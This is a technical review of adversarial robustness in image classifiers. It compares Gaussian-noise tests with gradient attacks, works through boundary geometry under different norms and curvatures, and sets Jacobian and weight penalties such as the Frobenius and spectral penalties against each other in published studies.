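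Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one that has them.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling within the budget finds damaging changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does no more damage.

Any of these signs is good reason to distrust a score, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some models with masked gradients show none of the signs. Carlini and colleagues give much the same warning about their own longer checklist. They want testers to study how a particular model might defeat the standard attacks and then design an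 attack for that model.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains a common reference point, and Robey (2024) compares a new attack with it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) report better accuracy under FGSM and PGD for networks that learned partly from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. They limit the claim to budgets of at most 1/255 and state that they did not test larger budgets or use AutoAttack. Any comparison of regularisers that uses no attack stronger than PGD needs a similar caveat.

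### Gaussian noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues propose checking a defence without an attack, by measuring accuracy under Gaussian noise. If the defence moves errors further from the images, random noise should usually reach fewer of them, so this accuracy should improve. A defence that only spoils the gradients does not improve it.

They tested this on published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already traced to masked gradients. All of these alter the image before the network classifies it:

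- reducing the number of brightness levels
- JPEG compression
- Pixel Deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones
- total variation minimisation, which smooths the image
- a denoising network guided by the classifier's internal features
- resizing and padding the image at random.

Ford and colleagues plotted accuracy against σ for each defence and found that none improved accuracy under noise. They conclude that the inventors could have used this test to discover the problem, and they advise strong scepticism towards any defence said to be robust to attack but not shown to do better on noisy or otherwise altered images.

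The check takes little compute, but the experiment included only defences that had already been broken, so it can't show how often a sound defence would fail the check. Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained ImageNet model to include because no robust one was publicly available. On CIFAR-10, however, they found that adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 59.3% to 82.8%, averaged over five severities.

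A model can also pass a noise test without being robust to attack. The noise-trained network in PRBench performed well under weak noise but failed almost completely under attack. A defence that combined noise training with masked gradients could therefore appear robust on both the noise test and the attack test.

The check can also reject a model whose adversarial robustness has really improved. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with noise at σ = 0.3. It scored 78.2%, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%. The order reverses under attack. A network from Mądry and colleagues scores 88.5% at ε = 0.3 under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack, whereas their ordinary network falls to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

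Ford and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that the network learned to apply a threshold, treating each pixel as ink or background. To withstand changes of 0.3 to both black and white pixels, a single threshold must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Gaussian noise has no maximum size. At σ = 0.3, it pushes about 16% of black pixels above 0.3 and about 1% above 0.7, so thresholding would leave specks of ink scattered across the background.

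## Why the two tests can disagree: boundary distance, norms and curvature

The adversarially trained MNIST network withstands attacks that fool an ordinary network, but it makes more mistakes on noisy images. A linear classifier with two classes is the easiest place to see how the two tests can disagree, because its margin and weights determine both results exactly.

### Exact results for a linear score

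Let m be the margin of a correctly classified image. When the pixels change by δ, the margin becomes

m + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …,

where the weight w_i is the rate at which the margin rises as pixel i brightens.

Gaussian noise gives each δ_i an independent normal value with standard deviation σ, so pixel i shifts the margin by a normal amount with variance w_i²σ². A sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The total shift therefore has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The classifier makes a mistake when the shift wipes out the whole margin, which takes a draw at least m/(σ‖w‖₂) standard deviations below the mean. Without clipping,

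noise error = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

For an ℓ2 attack, the change in the margin equals ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. It is lowest when δ points exactly opposite to w, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. The attack succeeds if

ε‖w‖₂ ≥ m.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the worst change to a linear score is the FGSM step, in which pixel i lowers the margin by ε|w_i|. Together the pixels lower it by ε‖w‖₁, and the attack succeeds if

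ε‖w‖₁ ≥ m.

The smallest damaging change therefore has size m/‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and m/‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the distance for every ℓp norm. In the ℓ1 norm it is m divided by the largest absolute weight, because an attacker limited by that norm does best to change only the most influential pixel.

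For a single image and a flat boundary between two classes, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is D = m/‖w‖₂. The noise error is Φ(−D/σ), and an ℓ2 attack succeeds when ε is at least D. A larger D is better on both tests, so they can't rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

The formula also works for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise. Han and colleagues show that when many pixels contribute to the score and no small group of them dominates, the total shift is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. For uniform noise between −a and a, for example, σ is a/√3.

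### Why random noise rarely finds a nearby error

Ford and colleagues use the noise formula to calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the clean image. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, the noise vector at this σ typically has length 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is, yet the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

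This is possible because only movement straight towards the boundary matters. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction, regardless of the number of pixels. Nearly all of its length comes from the other 3,071 directions, which run parallel to the boundary. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

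Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the σ that gives a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error they found was close to 2.33σ, as it would be for a linear model. These distances are upper limits because PGD can miss closer errors, and the search was limited to a distance of 1.

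The formula uses the rate of one kind of mistake to predict the distance to that class, which may not be the nearest one. In an ImageNet example, a network labels 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur.

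Fawzi and colleagues describe the same geometry by how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, where d is the number of pixel values, so reaching a flat boundary at distance D takes a movement of roughly √d × D. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

They also study an attacker who can choose the worst change only within a random subspace of k dimensions. The direction straight to the boundary has about √(k/d) of its length in such a subspace, so the smallest damaging change there is about √(d/k) × D. When k = d, this is the full attack. When k is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change ten times as long, which may still be hard to see. Across four network-dataset pairs, with k ranging from 1% to 100% of d, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted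 ones.

For a curved boundary, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the rule still holds up to constant factors if the curvature is low enough. They imagine the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most sharply bent point, on the tighter side, and define the curvature κ as one divided by the radius of that ball. Their condition is

κ × D ≤ (0.2/ζ) × k/d,

where ζ is a number above 1 that depends on k and on how certain the result has to be. The ball's radius must then be at least 5ζd/k times the boundary distance. For k at 1% of d this is 500ζ times, and for a single random direction on CIFAR-10 it is more than 15,000 times. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more curved boundary may still follow the rule.

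Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure κ in such high dimensions, so they estimated it from two-dimensional slices through the boundary. By that rough estimate, the condition held for k down to about a thousandth of d, which is still far above k = 1, the case of a single random direction. Franceschi and colleagues tested truly random noise on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, and found that a version of the √d rule accurately predicted the network's tolerance on 200 images.

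### What noise errors imply about the clean image

One result connects noise and attacks without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary. Suppose a classifier makes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, this is the same 0.23 as before. A flat boundary is the best possible case. If the errors have any other shape with the same probability, a typical noisy copy is at least as close to one.

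The guarantee applies to the noisy copies, but attacks usually start from the clean image. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong about everything further away. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noise vectors are longer than 5.71, so the noise error is 1%. A typical noisy copy, at a distance of 5.54, is 0.17 from an error, which satisfies the inequality. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as it would be from a flat boundary with the same noise error.

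The nearest error could also be much closer to the clean image than 0.23. An attacker could easily target a tiny region of errors at a distance of 0.05, but random noise would almost never land in it. Ford and colleagues' title describes adversarial examples as "a natural consequence of test error in noise". This claim is a theorem for noisy images, but for clean images it rests on the empirical finding that the boundaries of the networks they tested were close enough to flat.

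The inequality implies that noisy copies at σ = 0.6 can typically be 5 or more from the nearest error only if the error rate in noise is below 10⁻¹⁵. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD. The five networks they tested were already close to the limit set by the inequality, so making noisy images much safer from attack would also require reducing errors in noise.

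### Different norms

Many papers compare Gaussian noise with an ℓ∞ attack. For a linear score, robustness to the noise depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and robustness to the attack depends on their ℓ1 norm. Two classifiers can have the same value for one norm and very different values for the other.

Two hypothetical linear classifiers for MNIST-sized images each have a margin of 0.9. One has a weight of 1/28 on each of the 784 pixels, and the other has a weight of 1/4 on each of 16 pixels and zero on the rest.

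| | 784 weights of 1/28 | 16 weights of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 28 | 4 |
| Noise error at σ = 0.3, without clipping | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Smallest damaging ℓ2 change | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Smallest damaging ℓ∞ change | 0.032 | 0.225 |
| Smallest damaging ℓ1 change | 25.2 | 3.6 |

Gaussian noise affects both classifiers equally, and so do ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the first classifier's margin by 2.8 but the second's by only 0.4, so it changes only the first classifier's label. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 10 changes only the second's label, provided that the pixel values can change enough without leaving their allowed range. So it makes little sense to call either classifier more robust to attack without naming the norm.

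The ratio of a weight vector's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm is 1 when one pixel carries all the weight and √d when all d pixels carry equal weight. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, to do the same damage as an ℓ∞ attack, random noise needs a per-pixel limit that is larger by this ratio, up to a constant factor. If only one pixel matters, both noise and attack affect the output only by changing that pixel, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing the direction. For weights in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 22 on MNIST.

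In their experiments, real classifiers fell near the spread-out end of this range. An estimate based on random weights accurately predicted how much noise a linear MNIST classifier could tolerate. It also worked for VGG-19, with noise shaped by several different norms. Neither classifier had special training for robustness, so a regulariser could still produce a network with much more concentrated weights.

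*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) provides more evidence from attacks on an ImageNet network. It used 10,000 photographs and allowed PGD to alter only a random subset of the pixel values each time. In a linear model, 1% of the pixels hold about 1% of the weights' ℓ1 norm but 10% of their ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ∞ attack on those pixels should need 100 times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 attack only 10 times. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the budgets this way, the success curves for different subsets almost coincided. They found the same pattern in smaller networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that the linear formulas describe real networks fairly well.

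A regulariser can therefore change how a model ranks under ℓ∞ attack without changing its noise score, by spreading the same ℓ2 norm over more or fewer pixels.

### Different spreads of boundary distance

Even if every boundary is flat and the attack uses the ℓ2 norm, the two tests can rank regularisers differently over a whole test set, because they summarise the same boundary distances D in different ways. The attack error is the share of images with D at most ε, and the noise error is the average of Φ(−D/σ) over all images.

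Suppose every image is 0.3 from model A's boundary, while 90% of images are 1.0 from model B's boundary and the other 10% are 0.05 from it.

| Test | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.13% | 3.1% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 27% | 6.6% |
| ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.2 | 0% | 10% |
| ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 10% |

At σ = 0.1, an image at a distance of 0.3 from the boundary is misclassified in about one in 740 noise draws, while an image at 0.05 is misclassified in 31% of them. B's few vulnerable images produce nearly all of its noise errors, and these are enough to make A look better under noise. An attack with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on every image in A but only on the vulnerable tenth in B, so B looks far better under attack.

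A paper that reported only the first and last rows might conclude that A resists noise and B resists attack, while one that reported only the other two might conclude the reverse. The tests differ here in how far from the boundary an image can be and still be misclassified. Noise at σ = 0.1 rarely changes the classification of an image more than 0.3 from the boundary, whereas an attack at ε = 0.5 counts images at distances of 0.05 and 0.49 equally as failures. A tester needs results at several values of both σ and ε to separate this effect from a real difference between noise and attacks.

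In real networks, the distance to the boundary varies widely between images. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.1 and computed each test image's error rate under noise. The rate was at least 1 in 1,000 for about 40% of the images. If the boundaries were flat, those images would be within 0.31 of an error and the rest would be farther away. Han and colleagues find that noise robustness differs markedly between classes in standard networks, so a regulariser might help some classes while leaving others close to the boundary.

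### Several output directions

With ten classes, noise moves ten scores at once. As derived earlier, their expected squared shift is σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian J, while an ℓ2 attack can shift them by at most ε times the spectral norm, under the linear approximation. The spectral norm is the largest singular value of J, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all of them. A matrix with ten rows has at most ten singular values above zero, so

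spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ √10 × spectral norm.

For example, one network might have ten singular values of 1, and another a single value of 3.16. Both have a Frobenius norm of 3.16, so noise causes the same mean-square shift in their scores. An attacker can shift the second network's scores 3.16 times as far as the first's.

With ten classes, that factor of 3.16 is the largest possible gap between two networks with the same Frobenius norm. Raising all ten scores equally changes no label, so only nine directions matter and the maximum factor for shifts that can affect a label is 3. This is small compared with the factor of 28 that can separate the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms on MNIST, but for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the limit is about 32.

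*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* offers some evidence that real attacks exploit the largest singular values. In CIFAR-10 networks, attacks aligned closely with the directions that the Jacobian of the last hidden layer stretches most, and adversarial training shrank the singular values considerably. The paper also lists the corresponding quantities for other budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget, the largest possible shift in any one score is ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of a row of J, so the difference between norms matters here too.

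A classifier with several classes also has several boundaries, and noise can cause an error by crossing any of them, while an attacker needs to cross only the nearest. Suppose that nine wrong classes each have a flat boundary at 2.33σ from the image, so noise has a 1% chance of crossing each one. If all nine boundaries coincide, the noise error is 1%. If they are perpendicular to each other, it is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. An ℓ2 attack gives the same result in both cases because the distance to the nearest boundary is the same.

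Han and colleagues give an exact formula for a linear classifier with any number of classes. It replaces Φ with a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations depend on the angles between the boundaries. The formula takes much less computation than plain sampling, which needed around 10,000 noisy copies per image to give a stable estimate. In the networks they examined, the boundaries were far from perpendicular, so the 8.6% in the example is an extreme case.

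Training can change which classes lie near an image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the closest boundary around CIFAR-10 test images, then for the closest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. Each time, they recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary. For eight of the ten classes, adversarial training made the mix of wrong classes more even. For deer images, for example, the entropy of the mix, a measure of its evenness, rose from 1.41 to 1.98. If this brings more classes within reach of the noise, adversarial training would improve noise accuracy by less than the gain in boundary distance suggests.

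### Curved boundaries

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature. In their convention, curvature is positive when the boundary bends towards the image on either side of its nearest point, and negative when it bends away. Ordinary networks tended to have negative average curvature near the images. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

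They found more extreme curvature in the directions an attack uses than in random ones. Fawzi and colleagues' slices each combine the attack direction with a random one, so they may make the boundary look flatter than it is where attackers search.

Very slight curvature can change a noise result, because noise travels so far sideways. If a boundary has curvature κ in some direction, then moving a distance s in that direction brings it closer or takes it further away by about κs²/2. The noise moves sideways in d − 1 directions at once, and s² averages σ² in each, so the total effect is about

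κσ²d/2,

where κ is now the average curvature. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, σ²d/2 is about 15. An average curvature of 0.01, which corresponds to a radius of 100, shifts the boundary by 0.15. Take the earlier example with an error at a distance of 0.23:

| Average curvature | Effective distance for noise | Noise error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (recedes) | 0.39 | 0.006% |
| 0 (flat) | 0.23 | 1% |
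| +0.01 (wraps around) | 0.08 | 21% |

The nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 in all three rows, so an ℓ2 attack gives the same result for each. The factor of d in this estimate may also explain why Fawzi and colleagues need such a strict curvature condition.

If the decision boundaries of ordinary networks curve away from the input, these networks are more robust to Gaussian noise than their small boundary distances suggest. A regulariser that pushes the boundary away but also flattens it removes some of this protection, so it could improve adversarial robustness a lot and noise robustness much less.

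The measurements of Ford and colleagues fit this only in part. Adversarial training increased both the boundary distance and the tolerance to noise, but affected the distance more, while training on noisy images did more for the tolerance. However, the adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear ratio of all the networks they compared, with boundaries further away than its noise errors would predict. Flattening alone should have brought it closer to the ratio. The greater variety of nearby classes may explain part of this. With nine perpendicular boundaries at equal distances, a total noise error of 1% corresponds to a distance of 3.06σ, instead of 2.33σ for a single boundary. PGD may also have missed nearer errors and so overestimated the distance.

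A missed error can look just like a curved boundary, as some results of Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) illustrate. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, they prove that a random change of length up to R crosses a flat boundary at distance D with a probability of at most

½ × (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2),

which shrinks exponentially as d grows. They then trained networks to separate pairs of classes, measured the smallest successful attack on each image, and tried 2,000 random changes that were up to several times as long. For a typical pair of CIFAR-10 classes, changes up to five times as long as the attack caused at least one error on 2.6% of the images they had managed to attack. Changes up to ten times as long did so on 41%.

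Sutton and colleagues emphasise that noise rarely causes errors. This is fair for the shorter changes, but for the longer ones, errors were far more common than a flat boundary allows. By their formula, the chance of even one error in 2,000 tries is at most about 1 in 5,000 when R is ten times D. Either the boundaries wrap around the images or the attack overestimated the distances. Overestimation alone could explain the errors, because a flat boundary would produce an error on roughly half of the images if the true distances were about three-fifths of the measured ones. An overestimate of that size is plausible because the attack searched only one direction per image for the smallest damaging change.

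Small pockets of errors, the most extreme departure from a flat boundary, may help to explain an asymmetry in PRBench. Across most of the benchmark's models, Zhang and colleagues find that adversarial training improves robustness to both random and worst-case changes, while methods aimed only at random changes give up worst-case robustness. Adversarial training aims to push away all nearby errors, and doing so usually leaves fewer for noise to hit. A method aimed only at noise needs to remove just the errors that random draws are likely to reach, so it can leave a small pocket right next to the image.

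The adversarially trained MNIST network is the clearest exception to the first half of that pattern. If its boundaries were flat, its resistance to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 would imply a margin above 0.3‖w‖₁. Noise at σ = 0.3 would then cross each boundary with probability below Φ(−‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂). With the weight spread equally over just 16 pixels, that probability would be less than 1 in 30,000, but the network misclassifies more than a fifth of the noisy digits.

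Ford and colleagues conclude that the network violates the linearity assumption. If the network thresholds each pixel, as they suspect, the safe region around a digit is shaped like a box. An ℓ∞ attack within the budget stays inside this box, but Gaussian noise can fall outside it if any one of hundreds of pixels changes too much.

The network did even worse with pepper noise, which turns random pixels black. With a fifth of the pixels blackened, it scored 27.5%, while the ordinary network scored 81.4%. Ford and colleagues also warped the digits at random, which moves pixels instead of changing each one's brightness independently. On the warped digits, the network did slightly better than the ordinary one, scoring 93.2% compared with 89.5%.

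## Penalties on weights and derivatives: near-equal under noise, unequal under attack

Adversarial training runs an attack at every update, which makes training several times slower. Penalties on the weights or on the input Jacobian reduce the network's sensitivity directly, without running attacks during training. Johansson and colleagues compared four such penalties and found only partial support for the expectation that a less sensitive network does better under both Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations.

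| Penalty | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | λ × sum of the squared weights |
| Layer bound | λ × sum over layers of ‖W_l‖₂² |
| Frobenius penalty | λ × average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the batch |
| Exact spectral penalty | λ × average of ‖J(x)‖₂ over the batch |

W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, and J(x) is the input Jacobian at a training image x. The subscripts 2 and F mean the spectral and Frobenius norms.

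### How training computes each penalty

The gradient of a squared weight is proportional to the weight, so weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each update. In a linear classifier, the weights are the entries of the Jacobian, so weight decay is identical to the Frobenius penalty, as Hoffman and colleagues point out. In a deeper network, the two penalties can differ. For example, in a chain of two layers with one weight each, weights of 1 and 1 give the same Jacobian as weights of 10 and 0.1, because both pairs multiply the input by 1, but the sums of squared weights are 2 and 100.01.

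The layer bound, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, relies on a property of ReLU networks. A ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone, so for a given image each neuron is either on or off. The Jacobian is then a product of matrices,

J = W_L Z_{L−1} W_{L−1} … Z_1 W_1,

where each Z has a 1 on its diagonal for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and no Z has a norm above 1. If every layer has a small norm, the Jacobian must have a small norm too.

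The bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while the next does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true norm is 1. Johnson and Rim (2026) note in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that the bound is exact only when the strongest directions of successive layers line up, which they generally don't. The penalty therefore restricts the network more than robustness requires.

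Computing the squared Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per class. Hoffman and colleagues replace these passes with a random projection. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, and use the identity

‖J‖_F² = C × average of ‖vJ‖² over all such v,

where C is the number of classes. One backward pass through the single number v·f(x) gives vJ. For the earlier toy classifier whose Jacobian has the rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), one draw can give anything from 0 to 16, but the average is 8, the correct value.

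Averaging over a batch reduces this variation. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the relative variance of one draw is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) for C classes. With ten classes this is 1.5, so the estimate for one image can have a standard deviation of 122% of the true value, but the average over 100 images is typically off by about 12% or less. In their MNIST experiment, training with one draw per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty, and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

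Johansson and colleagues estimate the exact spectral norm by power iteration:

1. Draw a random change v to the pixels, with length 1.
2. Pass v forwards through the network without its biases, keeping each ReLU on or off as it was for the original image. This gives u = Jv.
3. Rescale u to length 1 and pass it backwards through the network, which gives Jᵀu.
4. Take the length of Jᵀu as the estimate. To improve it, rescale Jᵀu to length 1 and return to step 2 with this as the new v.

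Each round turns v towards the direction that the network stretches most. Suppose J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so its spectral norm is 3. Starting from v = (0.6, 0.8), one round gives an estimate of 2.77 and two rounds give 3.00. Johansson and colleagues found one round accurate enough. On their small network, this was around a hundred times faster than computing the whole Jacobian and its singular values.

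### What the penalties should do to the two tests

Under the linear approximation, the Frobenius penalty most directly limits the effect of Gaussian noise, and the exact spectral penalty most directly limits the effect of an ℓ2 attack. If the singular values of J are 3 and 1, reducing the larger one by 0.1 lowers the squared Frobenius norm by 0.59, and reducing the smaller one by 0.1 lowers it by 0.19. The spectral norm falls only if the larger one does. The Frobenius penalty therefore acts on every direction in which noise can change the output, while the spectral penalty concentrates on the one that an ℓ2 attacker would choose.

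With ten classes, however, the Frobenius norm is at most √10 times the spectral norm, so a large reduction in one also reduces the other. The two penalties should not differ greatly on either test.

The link to ℓ∞ attacks is weaker because their damage depends on the ℓ1 norms of the Jacobian's rows, which none of the four penalties measures. Hoffman and colleagues argue that shrinking the Frobenius norm also shrinks the sum of the absolute entries, because this sum is at most √(dC) times the Frobenius norm for d pixel values and C classes. For MNIST that factor is √7,840, or about 89. Two networks with the same Frobenius norm, and so the same penalty, can therefore have very different ℓ1 norms.

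Scaling down the last layer also lowers all four penalties, but it shrinks the margins in proportion and leaves the decision boundaries unchanged. The ordinary loss discourages this, because smaller scores make predictions less confident, but doesn't prevent it. A lower Jacobian norm therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is more robust.

### Gains on both tests in 2019

Hoffman and colleagues trained a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on MNIST. They compared their Frobenius penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These are averages over five runs:

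| Regulariser | Clean accuracy | Frobenius norm of J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Frobenius penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 |

The penalty cut the norm to a thirtieth of its original value without reducing clean accuracy. The network with the Frobenius penalty was the most robust to Gaussian noise.

The penalty also did well under two attacks. Hoffman and colleagues report that, on its own, it beat adversarial training against both PGD, with steps of 1/255 and a cap of 32/255 on the change to each pixel, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label.

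The adversarial training in that comparison was weak. It used single FGSM steps with budgets drawn between 0 and 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125. Every network in the attack comparison also used weight decay and dropout, so the experiment shows that adding the Frobenius penalty to them helps, but not how weight decay alone would compare with the penalty under attack.

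Hoffman and colleagues also varied λ. They found that a stronger penalty generally made the networks more robust, and they could typically double the distance needed to fool a network before clean accuracy suffered much. In the table, adding the penalty to a network with weight decay lowers the norm roughly fourfold, if dropout's own effect is small. A fourfold fall in the norm for a twofold gain in distance would suggest that part of the fall comes from smaller scores rather than more distant boundaries.

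### A near-tie under noise in 2022

Johansson and colleagues added the exact spectral penalty and the layer bound to the comparison, and tuned every method in the same way. On KMNIST and FashionMNIST they trained a LeNet with each combination of two learning rates, two batch sizes and four values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. They trained five networks per combination and kept the combination with the lowest average validation loss. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16, a larger convolutional network, and tuned only λ. The clean accuracies, with standard deviations over the five runs, were:

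| Method | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact spectral penalty | 90.20 ± 0.61 | 96.61 ± 0.14 | 91.10 ± 0.06 |
| Frobenius penalty | 90.21 ± 0.69 | 96.39 ± 0.08 | 91.00 ± 0.16 |
| Layer bound | 89.37 ± 0.70 | 95.72 ± 0.21 | 90.66 ± 0.26 |
| Weight decay | 89.94 ± 0.76 | 95.58 ± 0.05 | 90.64 ± 0.30 |
| None | 88.59 ± 0.67 | 94.36 ± 0.26 | 90.35 ± 0.28 |

On KMNIST and FashionMNIST, penalising the exact spectral norm clearly beats penalising the bound, which fits the argument that the bound restricts a network too much. Its lead over the Frobenius penalty is much less certain, at about three standard errors on KMNIST and about one on FashionMNIST, and it has no lead on CIFAR-10.

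The robustness tests used only KMNIST and FashionMNIST images, which were clipped after Gaussian noise was added. The plots show how far each method's accuracy fell from its own clean accuracy, with no large difference between the methods at any noise level.

They then ran three attacks, each with a cap of 32/255 per pixel:

- PGD on the ordinary loss.
- TPGD, which runs the same kind of search but tries to move the softmax probabilities as far as possible from those of the clean image. It ignores the correct label.
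- Square, the random search that uses no gradients.

The methods performed differently under adversarial attack. The exact spectral penalty consistently did best under PGD and TPGD on KMNIST, but every other penalty except weight decay had the smallest average drop for at least one combination of dataset and attack.

Johansson and colleagues claim the KMNIST lead only for the two gradient attacks, not for Square. Partial gradient masking could produce a lead that appears only when the attack uses gradients. But Square also searches less efficiently, which could obscure a real difference. They did not run an ensemble such as AutoAttack, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

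The published version, *Improved Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2023), makes a more modest claim. Its abstract describes the exact spectral and Frobenius penalties as comparable in performance, and reports that the exact spectral penalty outperforms weight decay and the layer bound. With ten classes, the inequality between the two norms would suggest comparable performance. The evidence is therefore stronger for preferring a Jacobian penalty to weight decay than for preferring one Jacobian penalty to the other.

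### Why the two studies disagree about noise

Hoffman and colleagues found a clear advantage for the Frobenius penalty under noise, but Johansson and colleagues found almost none. Tuning may well explain the difference. Hoffman and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 partly for its results on noisy images, but took the settings for weight decay and dropout from standard implementations. Johansson and colleagues chose every λ by validation loss on clean images. Since robustness generally rises with λ, a penalty tuned on noise should do better under noise than an equally good penalty tuned on something else.

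Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hoffman and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 with MNIST noise in mind, then reused it on CIFAR-10 without further tuning, and the penalty still improved accuracy under noise.

The way the studies report their results can't explain the disagreement either. Johansson and colleagues subtract each method's clean accuracy, and Hoffman and colleagues do not. But the clean accuracies on MNIST are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, so subtracting them could change the gap between two noise curves by at most that much.

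The datasets may matter, because clipping brightens more of an MNIST image than of a FashionMNIST one. If the Frobenius penalty mainly makes a network less sensitive to a brighter background, it would help most on images with a lot of black. But KMNIST characters are also light shapes on black, so this doesn't easily explain the near-tie there. It also can't explain the gain on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are too far from black for clipping to matter.

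The networks also differed. Hoffman and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that levels off for large inputs, while Johansson and colleagues designed their algorithm around the ReLU. Hoffman and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 250 passes through the MNIST training set, while Johansson and colleagues trained their LeNets for 50. Neither study varied these choices, so their effect is unknown.

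An appendix by Hoffman and colleagues contains a small example of the later pattern. They trained ResNet-18, a deeper network, on ImageNet without the Frobenius penalty and with it at three strengths. The penalty improved accuracy under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not visibly under Gaussian noise. They suggest that the network was already robust to noise, but leave the question open.

Another possible explanation is the size of the noise. The penalty measures the Jacobian only at the training images, while noise with σ = 0.1 moves an ImageNet photograph by about 39 in the ℓ2 norm. The Jacobian at the clean image may be a poor guide to how the network behaves that far away. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest successful change, so it stays much closer to the clean image. However, the experiment used only one training run per setting, and Hoffman and colleagues call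 the results preliminary.

### Counting steps instead of raising the budget

Johansson and colleagues strengthened their attacks by increasing the number of iterations, with the cap fixed at 32/255. If PGD starts from the clean image, a pixel can reach the cap only after at least 16 steps of 2/255, so below 16 the number of steps limits how far each pixel can change. Beyond that, extra steps only improve the search within the cap.

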